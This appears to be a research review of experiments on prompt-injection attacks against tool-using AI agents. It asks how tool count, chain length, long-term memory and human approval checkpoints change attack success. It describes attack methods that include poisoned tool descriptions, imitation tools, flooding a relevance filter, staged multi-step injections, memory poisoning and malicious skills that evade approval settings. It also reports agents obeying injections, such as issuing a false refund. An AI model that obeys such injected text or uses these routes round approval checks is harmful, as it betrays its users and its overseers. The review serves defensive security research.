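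For the same model, the browser result without safeguards is 16 times the contest result. But the contest required attackers to conceal their attacks and counted every attempt, including clumsy ones by amateurs, while the browser test used an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Those differences could produce most of the gap even if the tools were identical, so the ratio doesn't show how much more exploitable browsing makes an agent.

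The same problem can arise within one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on agents that also have benign tools with attacks on agents that don't. A simple average of their published rates is 27% for the types of attack they ran with benign tools and 54% for those they ran without, which makes it look as though extra tools halve an agent's exposure.

But the two groups contain different attacks. The needless-parameter attack, which succeeded 77% of the time, is in the group without benign tools. The group with benign tools includes attacks that can fail simply because the agent picks a genuine tool instead of the malicious one. The averages would probably differ even if benign tools had no effect on the model's judgement. Running the same attacks on the same model with and without the benign tools would isolate the effect of those tools, as the BLINDSPOT experiments do for the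 length of the action chain.

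## Experiments that change the number of tools

Adding a tool to an agent can expose it to text that an attacker may have written, as a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers does, or let it take another sensitive action, such as making a payment. It also gives the model more tools to choose from, which can make it harder to find the right one for the user's task or the attacker's. Some of these effects can raise the attack success rate (ASR) while others lower it, so a change in ASR after someone adds tools doesn't by itself reveal its cause.

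### Turning tools on and off

The simplest experiment compares a model with tools to the same model without them. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran this comparison using three automated multi-turn jailbreak methods. They tried to get Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to comply with 200 harmful requests from a standard test set. Because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of hostile text arriving through a tool.

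| Attack method | ASR without tools | ASR with tools | Requests where only the version with tools succeeded | Requests where only the version without tools succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91% | 78% | 11 | 37 |
| ActorAttack | 51% | 56% | 42 | 32 |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Each row compares a method only with itself, because the methods did not all use the same scoring instructions. The decreases for Crescendo and X-Teaming are far too large to be due to chance. For ActorAttack, tools changed the outcome of 74 of the 200 requests, 42 upward and 32 downward, which raised the average by only five points. This is weak evidence of a real increase, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time if tools made no difference.

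Dou and Yang suggest two reasons for the fall: tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, and the calls and their results use up context. Their experiment can't separate the two. Filling the conversation with the same amount of irrelevant text, but no tools, would show how much of the fall comes from the text alone.

A lower success rate also doesn't always mean a lower risk, since a model with tools can take actions as well as produce text. Crescendo's success rate fell from 91% to 78%, but the expected damage per attempt would stay the same if each success did 17% more damage.

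### Longer lists

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tools directly. One tool on the agent's list belonged to the attacker, and the attack succeeded if the agent called that tool at the moment the attacker intended. The agent ran on Qwen-2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, and did research on Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues tested one version of the attack tuned on a list of 3 tools and another tuned on larger lists.

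| Tools on the agent's list | ASR after tuning on 3 tools | ASR after tuning on larger lists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 8 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 0% | 67% |

When the attacker practised on larger tool lists, the attack worked as often with 20 tools as with 8 (last column). This suggests that much of the protection that long lists seemed to give in the middle column came from a mismatch between the list the attacker had practised on and the one the agent used.

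Each cell is based on just six trials, which share a task and differ only in when the attack arrives. The fall from 100% to 67% in the last column is a difference of two trials, so it is weak evidence that longer lists hinder a prepared attacker. The difference between 0% and 67% at 20 tools is more convincing, but it is still only four trials on one small model.

How well an attacker can prepare depends on which tools the agent uses. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of task and the tools involved, and note that anyone can download and run many popular MCP servers. A company's private tools would be harder to copy. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that limited knowledge of the tools reduced the attacker's success less. It tests a different attack, which rewrites a tool's name and description to make agents choose it. Agents chose the attacker's tool about 73% of the time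 when the attacker could see only that tool, and 81.6% when the attacker could see the whole list.

### More hostile tools

In SEAL, the attacker had only one tool, no matter how long the tool list became. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, increased the number of hostile tools. They connected an agent to two MCP servers. One offered a genuine tool for fetching a dataset, and the other offered 1, 3, 5 or 10 imitations of it. They counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used an imitation, a mistake they call misbinding.

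The imitations varied in how closely they matched the real tool's name, description and inputs. The table gives the attacker's success rates when the imitations copied the name and accepted the same inputs but had unrelated descriptions. The last column shows what the rate for ten tools would be if each imitation succeeded independently at the rate measured for one.

| Model | 1 imitation | 3 | 5 | 10 | Expected for 10 if independent |
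|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 40% | 86% | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 68% | 70% | 76% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 30% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 96% |

Qwen3.7 Max's attack success rate closely follows the independence formula. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro become more vulnerable as imitations are added to the tool list, but much more slowly than the formula predicts. DeepSeek V3 becomes less vulnerable, until the attack succeeds no more often with ten imitations than with none. In a fifth model, adding imitations made almost no difference. An owner therefore could not apply the curve measured on one model to another.

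Claude Sonnet 5 often asked the user which tool to use instead of choosing one. When the imitations copied the real tool's name and description but required the wrong inputs, the model asked in 22% of runs with one imitation and in every run with ten. This condition is the clearest case of a harder choice hindering both the attacker, who never succeeded, and the user, who with ten imitations never got the dataset without answering a question.

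The quality of the imitations mattered more than their number. One imitation that copied the name, description and inputs fooled GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 in every run. Ten imitations that copied the name and description but required the wrong inputs fooled GPT-5.4 34% of the time and never fooled the other four models.

Anbiaee and colleagues tested only one harmless task. Where the software did not allow duplicate names, they gave the extra imitations slightly different ones, so the number of tools and the similarity of their names changed together. The share of hostile tools also rose as the list grew, from one in two to ten in eleven. The results therefore apply to an attacker who floods the list, and may not apply to an owner who connects ten legitimate tools.

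### Hiding tools from an agent

Another way to vary the tool set is to start with a long list and hide part of it. Iyer and Babu did this in RiskGate, an environment with 100 tools. They wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorized its use, and planted instructions in emails or files telling the agent to send, share or delete something. They worded each instruction three ways, so they tested each method of choosing which tools to show against 240 attacks.

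Most of these tests used a scripted agent instead of a language model. The script followed every planted instruction if the tool it required was visible. The attack success rate therefore measures how often a filter left that tool visible when the attack needed it, which is an upper limit on how often a real model could have called it.

| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risk-bearing tools visible | ASR, scripted agent | ASR, seven language models |
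|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | Not tested |
| The ten that best matched the words of the request | 2.66 | 100% | Not tested |
| Those it had enough information to run | 1.51 | 75% | Not tested |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% | 25% for each |
| Those needed for the next step and authorized | 0.18 | 0% | 0% for each |

The number of visible risk-bearing tools was a poor predictor of attack success in these experiments. Matching tools to the request hid about 90% of the risk-bearing tools but stopped no attacks, probably because the tools an attacker wants often look relevant. For example, a request about an email matches send_email whether or not the user wants to send anything. Requiring authorization lowered the average number of visible risk-bearing tools by only 0.02 but stopped every remaining attack.

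The seven models included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS 120B and three of Amazon's Nova models. Iyer and Babu tested them with only the two strictest filters, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real model would have obeyed the instructions with all 100 tools visible. The identical rate of 25% comes from 20 of the 80 tasks, in which a risky tool offered a shortcut to the user's goal. The models may have had little opportunity to refuse, because the filter showed them very few tools and, where the software supported it, they had to choose one.

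The 0% result is firmer, because a model can't call a tool that the platform withholds. It holds only if the platform blocks calls to hidden tools and the attacker can't forge an authorization. Iyer and Babu tested the second condition by letting planted text mark an action as authorized. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with no authorization requirement.

With this protection, all seven models still completed every task that required an authorized action. But the filter needed careful tuning. When Iyer and Babu lowered its penalty for risky routes, it blocked half of the tasks in which the scripted agent needed authorization.

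### Filters on other people's tasks

Iyer and Babu wrote RiskGate's tasks, attacks and risk grades themselves, so their filter had an advantage because the test was built around its categories. AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tools, is a more independent test. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to test a filter that hides tools irrelevant to the user's task. Their attacks placed instructions in the descriptions of some tools to make the agent misuse others.

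| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 42% | 10% |
| User tasks completed, no attack | 78% | 69% |
| User tasks completed, under attack | 48% | 56% |

The filter lowered the share of tasks completed by nine percentage points when there was no attack and raised it by seven points when there was one. It would therefore increase the total number of completed tasks only if more than about 56% of tasks came under attack, which few owners would expect. The main reason to use the filter is thus the damage it prevents.

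The filter lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 10% in the travel tasks, but only from 44% to 19% in banking. In the office tasks, attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without the filter, and adding it lowered ordinary task completion from 78% to 58%.

*AgentSentry* (2026) also used AgentDojo to test a tool filter against attacks hidden in tool results. The filter reduced the average attack success rate to 5.6% on GPT-4o. On Qwen3-Max it stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86% to 6%. The paper attributes this drop to the filter's fixed list of allowed tools, which blocked legitimate multi-step work.

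A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) also recorded no successful attacks when a filter exposed only about 2.4 tools at a time. By comparison, attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time when the agent called tools in the ordinary way and 9.3% when it wrote code to call them. The paper gives much the same explanation as Iyer and Babu, that the agent usually could not call the tool the attacker needed. The pilot used one agent and six tasks, and only one style of attack ever worked.

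### Attacks that survive filtering

A filter can't hide a tool that the user's task requires. If the user asks the mail assistant to answer a message, the assistant needs its sending tool, and a hostile message may contain instructions to change the recipient. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, in which the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but with an argument the attacker chose. Iyer and Babu state that their filter doesn't prevent bad arguments. A shorter tool list can therefore stop an attack that needs an extra tool, but not one that misuses a tool the agent already needs.

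A filter meant to reduce an agent's exposure by giving it a very short list of tools can itself be attacked. The *Beyond Plain MCP* pilot added a hostile tool whose description said it must be selected for every task. A language model acting as the filter included that tool in all 39 tasks, though it never did so for two milder descriptions. A filter that scored each tool separately included the hostile one in 62% of tasks.

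Attackers may also crowd out legitimate tools. If a filter shows the agent only the ten tools most relevant to a request, an attacker who registers ten highly relevant tools could fill all ten places. *ToolFlood* (2026) calls this top-k domination, where k is the number of places. A large catalogue can therefore matter even when the agent sees only a small part of it.

Both weaknesses are reasons to keep authorization separate from relevance. A relevance filter reads descriptions that an attacker may have written. Iyer and Babu's authorization check relies on trusted facts instead.

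### Number, privilege or combination

The number of tools explains little of the difference in attack success in these experiments. RiskGate's word-matching filter hid most of the risky tools but stopped no attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' small test, a prepared attacker did as well against an agent with 20 tools as against one with 8. Adding hostile tools had opposite effects in different models.

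Shi and colleagues give further evidence that which tools are poisoned matters more than how many. In their main tests, they poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing those that agents rarely used. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 10 of 97 tasks. They then poisoned far fewer descriptions, those of four important, frequently used tools, and added a decoy that resembled the attacker's target. Attacks succeeded in 19 of 97 tasks. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, and the decoy may account for part of it.

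The paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, also cut the attack success rate without taking any tools away. It checks each proposed call against the user's request and separates suspicious tools from the others, but leaves all of them available. It lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 43% to 2%. A version with only the checks also reached 2%, so the checks seem to have provided most of the security, while separating the tools preserved the agent's usefulness.

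Privilege, meaning what the agent can do when it reads the hostile text, explains much more than the number of tools does. Removing the one tool an attack needs reduces its success rate to zero, regardless of the model or how many other tools remain. This is almost true by definition, which is why it holds across seven models while the effect of the number of tools does not. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the attacks in the test. If every attack misused a tool that the task required, filtering out unneeded tools would prevent none of them.

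The evidence for combination is harder to separate from the evidence for privilege. In RiskGate, hostile text always reached the agent, so hiding send_email both removed a privilege and broke a dangerous combination. Iyer and Babu did not test the reverse case, in which the agent keeps send_email but reads only trusted messages. If privilege alone mattered, that agent would be as exposed as before, whereas under the combination model an indirect injection would have no way in.

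In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested six models in an agent with the dangerous combination of a secret, access to web pages an attacker could write, and tools that could send the secret out. GPT-4o refused every openly worded request to leak the secret, but the most effective requests that presented the leak as a routine technical requirement succeeded every time. The combination made the theft possible, but how often it succeeded depended on the wording.

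The defences that worked in these tests limited where data could go or isolated the capability the attacker needed. A model trained to resist injection still leaked the secret 32.5% of the time. As in the RiskGate results, restricting what the agent could do was more reliable than depending on the model to recognise an attack.

The experiments suggest that an agent's privileges explain differences in attack success better than the number of its tools does. The combination of tools best explains why a privilege becomes dangerous, but this explanation has been tested less directly. It helps the owner of a mail assistant to know whether the assistant can take a particular harmful action while a stranger's text is in its context. If it can, the attack's success rate depends heavily on the model and the attacker, and knowing the number of tools adds little to a prediction.

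Better data on long lists of unpoisoned tools could change this conclusion. Shi and colleagues tripled the number of tools in AgentDojo (from 11 to 33 in banking, for example) but published only the effect on speed. They also kept the share of poisoned tools constant, so the number of poisoned tools tripled too.

A cleaner test could start with a mail assistant that reads strangers' messages and has 20 read-only tools for internal documents. Adding 20 similar tools would change only the number of tools. Replacing one of the original tools with a sending tool would add a sensitive action, and letting outsiders edit one of the documents would add an untrusted input. Neither change would increase the number of tools. The attacker would need to practise separately on each version. Otherwise the test could repeat SEAL's misleading result, where 20 tools appeared safe because the attacker had prepared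 for three.

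## Experiments that change the length of the action chain

Researchers who test attacks on agents use "length" to mean three different things. The first is the position of the injection, such as whether a mail assistant reads the hostile message first or after nine ordinary ones. The second is the total amount of untrusted text the assistant reads. The third is the number of steps needed to achieve the attacker's goal. For example, forwarding a message takes fewer calls than finding an invoice, changing its bank details and sending it on. The attack success rate (ASR) tends to fall when the injection comes later and rise when the assistant reads more untrusted text, so longer chains can be riskier in one experiment but not in another.

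### The position of the injection

For *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) wrote 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, and planned a sequence of three tools for each. In each attack run, one tool's result contained an injected instruction, for example to email the data to an outside address. The attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as that address, appeared in a call to a tool that could act on it. All 460 runs cost 36 cents in total, so repeating them on newer models would be cheap.

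The older of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, gave these results in 20 runs per position:

| Position of the injection | Runs in which the agent met it | Runs in which it obeyed | ASR | Obeyed, as a share of those met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the fall occurred because the agent finished before it reached the injection. In one task, the user asks what meetings are scheduled for the week. The agent answered after checking only the calendar, so it met an injection there but not one in the contact list, the planned second tool. If the agent had obeyed 67% of the injections it met at every position, the ASR would still have fallen from 60% to 23% at the second position, close to the 20% that Rashidi measured.

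The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence about longer tasks, because every planned sequence ended after three tools. The agent reached those positions only when it made extra calls, which it did in 5 of 40 runs.

The agent may also have resisted later injections better, but the evidence is thin. It obeyed four of seven injections at the second position and two of seven at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results give the model a firmer sense of its task. But tasks that reach a third tool also differ in other ways from those that end after one, and those differences could produce the same pattern. Padding the context with neutral results before the injection would help separate the two explanations.

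A software bug also kept the injection from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position, which Rashidi counts as injections the agent never encountered. The bug affects a type of tool that appears only in the second or third position, so fixing the bug could raise the rates for later positions but not for the first.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection at any position, partly because it used tools less. When the injection was in the first tool result, the model made no tool calls in 9 of 20 runs, so it never encountered the injection in those runs. It did not follow the injection in the other 11. With no successes in 11 encounters, the true success rate could still be as high as about 24% at 95% confidence.

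### The amount of untrusted text

An attacker who can write to several sources doesn't have to choose a position. Rashidi combined the GPT-4o-mini results and found that the attack had succeeded at one position or another in 15 of the 20 tasks. Poisoning every result would therefore succeed in about 75% of tasks, compared with 60% for the first result alone. Treating the first three positions as independent gives a similar figure:

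1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 71%

Later injections are less likely to work, but each additional untrusted result still gives the attacker another chance. However, Rashidi did not test the agent with every result poisoned in the same run, and repeating a demand might make a model less likely to follow it.

The same reasoning limits the value of screening only the first tool result, which Rashidi recommends as a low-overhead minimum because 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. That share applies to an attacker who spreads injections evenly over five positions. As Rashidi acknowledges, an attacker who expects the screen could target the second result in file tasks, where the agent usually has to open a document. Three of four attacks at that position succeeded.

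### More turns with an attacker

In longer conversations, the attacker may also get more attempts. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, ran 13 models through conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. They measured how often the agent violated the scenario's policy, for instance by sharing a confidential file on the strength of an expired approval. They also tested the same configurations with fewer turns. Five of the models show the range:

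| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

For all 13 models, the failure rate was higher over the full conversation than in one turn, and it never fell as the turn limit rose. It grew more slowly than it would have if each turn were an independent attempt. If GPT-4o had an independent 5% chance of failing in every turn, it would have failed in 34% of eight-turn conversations, twice the measured 17%.

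Much of the increase probably comes from the attacker's persistence. The user is a source of the attack in 13 of the 22 attack types, and usually adapts each request to the agent's last answer. When Asif and colleagues hid those answers from the attacker, GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 22% to 11% and Opus 4.6's from 4% to 1%. GPT-4o also gave in later in 27% of the conversations in which it had first refused.

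An outsider who plants text on a web page usually cannot negotiate like this. The results by number of turns pool all the attack types, so they are a poor guide to how the risk of indirect injection grows with length. Asif and colleagues report separate full-length results for attacks that arrive through the agent's environment: 4% for Opus 4.6, 24% for GPT-4o and 44% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 scored 0% in Rashidi's tests. The two studies differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of failure, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length, but it does show that a model with a perfect score on three-tool tasks can still fail in other tests.

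Asif and colleagues also argue that failures tend to come late. In a sample of 16 unsafe conversations, none had failed by the fourth turn and only half by the eleventh. This sample cannot be typical of all the models, because Mistral Large 3's single-turn failure rate was already almost a third of its full-conversation rate.

### Goals that take several steps

Each extra step gives an attack another chance to fail, but splitting the attacker's goal into steps can also disguise it. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who wants an agent to send an email while it is adding a calendar event. A direct order to send the email would look irrelevant to the task, so the attacker first plants a reason to search the inbox, which makes sending an email look like a natural next step.

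*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current agents in long tasks. It tested attacks on Claude Code running Sonnet 5 and Codex running GPT-5.5, in runs that averaged about 25 tool calls. In one task, the agent had to issue refunds and flag any order that had already received one. The response to its first refund included a false note that the earlier refund for a flagged order had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the note and refunded the order again, for $3,612.59.

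Liu and colleagues confirmed 479 attacks of this kind, of which 62 took two steps, 237 took three and 180 took four or more. These counts don't show that three-step attacks work better than two-step ones, because Liu and colleagues designed each attack from a recording of the agent doing the same task, tried new designs after failures, and discarded any attack with only one step. They warn against reading the results as a success rate.

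The attacks show that long tasks offer little protection from a well-prepared attacker. For each agent, Liu and colleagues started from 320 recorded tasks and found at least one attack for every task that their automated judge counted as successful. They did not compare these tasks with shorter versions, so it remains unknown whether 25 calls expose an agent more than five do.

*ECLIPSE* (2026) introduces a benchmark with longer attacker goals, in which 116 of 120 malicious tasks involve at least five tool calls. Comparing its success rates with those from a benchmark with short goals would not isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the tasks and tools would differ too. A cleaner comparison would keep the attacker's final action the same and vary only the number of calls needed to reach it.

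Some defences depend less on how an attacker divides up the goal. *ROPE* (2026) describes one that checks where the values in a tool call come from. None of the staged injections it took from AgentLAB succeeded against this defence on any of three models. Staging changes what the agent reads and when, but it doesn't change the fact that an address came from the attacker's text. A check on values alone could still miss the refund attack, because the order, amount and payee all matched genuine records and only the reason to pay was false.

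### Limits on the number of calls

A step limit is one of the few ways an owner can directly control chain length. Rashidi tested limits of three, five and seven turns, but the paper contradicts itself about their effect. According to the abstract, the limit made no difference, while a summary chart shows attack success rising from 10% at three turns to 65% at five and seven. The detailed results support the abstract. With the injection in the first tool result, the ASR was 60% at three and five turns and 65% at seven, a difference of one run.

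A three-turn limit could hardly have stopped these attacks, because a successful one often took only two calls, one to read the injection and one to act on it. The planned tasks used three tools, so a limit low enough to block the attack would also have blocked most of the agent's work. This may not hold for longer tasks, where a low limit could stop an agent before it reached a late injection. A checkpoint before the harmful call could stop the attack without shortening the task.

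Limits are more useful against attacks that waste computation. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) reworded users' requests so that agents made more tool calls to reach much the same answer. With a limit of 15 calls, the attack added 2.1 calls on average for GPT-4o-mini and 3.3 for the open-weight model Qwen2-VL-7B. With a limit of 40, it added 1.7 and 3.6. Li and Wang conclude that the attack hardly depends on the limit.

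The averages may understate how many extra calls runs make under the higher limit, though. The attack raised the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's runs that reached 40 calls by 24 percentage points. For the overall average to rise by only 3.6 calls, those runs would have needed about 25 calls before the attack, so the average may leave out runs that hit the limit. Such a run uses 40 calls under the higher limit and 15 under the lower one.

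### Injections that outlast the session

An agent with long-term memory can carry an injection into later tasks, so a limit on each session may not end an attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that malicious outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about their users, which could influence later conversations.

A long session can give an attacker an opening. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that some agents summarise their context into memory when it fills up, so an attacker can pad a document to trigger the summary while the hostile text is still in the context. Across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, memory attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average. Dash and colleagues found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, but with only two agents, other design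 differences could explain the result.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a single injection in one tool result and tracked it through later tasks. Each later task started with a fresh context, so only memory could carry the injection forward. They had refined the attack text for each memory system beforehand in a separate test environment. One of the attacker's goals, taken from AgentDojo, was to make the agent send the "Important message!" email. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, in runs of 3 to 35 tasks.

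| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the injection | Later tasks in which it retrieved the injection | Agent obeyed, when retrieved | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
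| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

With A-MEM, the injection worked immediately in only 19% of runs, but in at least one later task in 71%. A test that stopped after the first task would have missed most of the affected runs. Storage alone was a poor predictor of the danger. Graphiti stored the injection every time, but its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of the full text, and those facts often left out the injection.

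The injection's position also mattered across sessions. When Yang and colleagues planted it halfway through a run, its success rate in the remaining tasks fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM, but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0. In mixed runs of up to 60 tasks, the injection's influence faded with time in four systems. With Letta, it continued to affect about 15% of tasks, even after more than 30 tasks had passed. This is probably because Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the agent's context.

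The agents in all these runs started with empty memories. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack's success rate in the mixed runs fell from 14% of later tasks to zero with Letta, and from 8% to 5% with Memora. The injection still took effect at least once in 45% of the Memora runs. Tests that start with an empty memory can therefore overstate the danger to an agent that its owner has used for months, and the size of the overstatement depends heavily on the memory system.

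## Experiments that change human approval

A checkpoint can stop a short attack that a step limit would let through, but only under three conditions. It must cover the kind of action the attacker wants, the software must run the check, and the approver must refuse. The share of attempted attacks that a checkpoint stops is therefore a product:

P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(check runs, if covered) × P(approver refuses, if asked)

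An experimenter can change an agent's approval settings and leave everything else alone, whereas moving up a scale of autonomy levels usually changes several things at once. Suppose a mail assistant's settings require approval for 80% of the actions that attackers attempt. If the approval check runs on 90% of those actions and the owner refuses half of the hostile requests it shows them, it stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of attacks.

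### Attacks that survive approval settings

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage and enforcement in open-source agents. The attacker has written a malicious skill that the user has installed. The paper's program, TrustProbe, searches an agent's code for routes from a skill's text to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It then writes trial skills, runs the agent on them and revises the ones that fail. Each trial skill contains a unique marker. A vulnerability counted only if the marker reached the sensitive operation by the expected route and a separate check confirmed a harmful effect, such as disclosing a test file.

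TrustProbe verified 104 vulnerabilities in 11 agents running without human approval. Of these, 49 let a skill's author run commands, 27 exposed files and 22 changed files. The other six involved network requests or injected code. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the differences between them come mainly from their software.

Wang and colleagues then replayed the attacks with approval switched on. Three agents had no approval settings in the mode tested, so the replay covered 89 vulnerabilities in the other eight. The agents ran without a human approver, under the strictest settings that allowed this, and the software rejected requests for approval or left them pending. The replay therefore shows what happens when no request is ever approved.

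| Agent | Vulnerabilities without approval | Still exploitable under the strictest settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 31 (34.8%) |

The overall rate depends heavily on OpenClaw. In the other seven agents, 9 of 65 vulnerabilities survived, or 14%.

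In nine of the 31 surviving cases, the settings covered the action but the software never ran the check. Six of these occurred because Kimi Code CLI accepted its user's blocking rules and then failed to load them at startup. The other three occurred because OpenClaw skipped the check on its default route for running local commands. In the other 22 cases, the approval system worked as designed but did not cover the operation. Nineteen of these occurred because OpenClaw's settings governed commands but not the reading or writing of files.

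File-disclosure vulnerabilities survived most often, in 14 of 20 cases, compared with 17 of 69 for all other types. Some approval systems let an agent read files without asking because reading changes nothing. Iyer and Babu's weighted sum treats tools that read similarly.

According to the logs, approval settings blocked 40 of the 58 attacks that failed. The other 18 did not recur, possibly by chance, because an agent can behave differently from one run to the next. If all 18 would have worked on another try, the surviving share would be 55% instead of 35%. Both figures are shares of known vulnerabilities, not attack success rates.

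### Ordinary skills and the same routes

Wang and colleagues also installed 633 real skills, from public marketplaces and official repositories, on every compatible agent. In 743 of 2,963 test runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation by one of the vulnerable routes. Skills often exist to supply a command or a web address, so this doesn't make them malicious. But small edits to copies of 15 skills produced complete attacks, including theft of credentials. All 15 had already reached a vulnerable route before the edits, so they don't give a success rate.

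Installing a skill can also weaken human approval. Qwen Code, for example, treats a skill's own list of allowed tools as permission to run them without asking. The agents' software also typically presents an installed skill as a procedure to follow. Wang and colleagues took 104 attacks that had worked as installed skills and pasted the same text into an ordinary user message, and only 33 worked. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of installation, because some of the 104 would have failed on a second run even as skills.

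### What people approve

The replay doesn't show how often a real person would refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The script had the assistant go beyond what the user had asked without any attacker prompting it.

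Yan compared three arrangements. With per-action approval, 34 people decided on every action. With automated review, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to 44 people. The remaining 35 people wrote reusable rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

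| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Reusable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions shown to people | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Of those, approved | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 133 (67%) |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, reusable rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The gap with automated review was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap with per-action approval was similar in the original sample, at 25.0 points.

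The rules blocked so little because people mostly left the decision for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. It is unclear why this group approved so many of the requests it saw. Its members saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them, so they judged a slightly different set than the others did.

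Under per-action approval, people approved 40% of requests overall, but they approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time and a public post about their travels only 21% of the time. Without the phone call, the overall rate falls to 32%. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since users can welcome help they did not ask for, and no real money or data was at stake. An attacker's request could be easier to refuse if it were a payment to a stranger, for example, or harder if it looked like part of the task. The 60% refusal rate in Yan's study is therefore only a rough guide to how people would respond to prompt injection.

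### How repeated prompts reduce the benefit

Anthropic ran an experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), with 1,053 paid professional testers who knew it only as a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

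Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them, is the obvious explanation for this fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. All the testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own code.

These refusal rates, combined with TrustProbe's results, show how much a checkpoint might help. Excluding the 18 attacks that did not recur, approval settings covered 49 of 71 vulnerabilities (69%), and the check ran on 40 of those 49 (82%). The last column assumes that 5% of attacks on a mail assistant succeed without a checkpoint.

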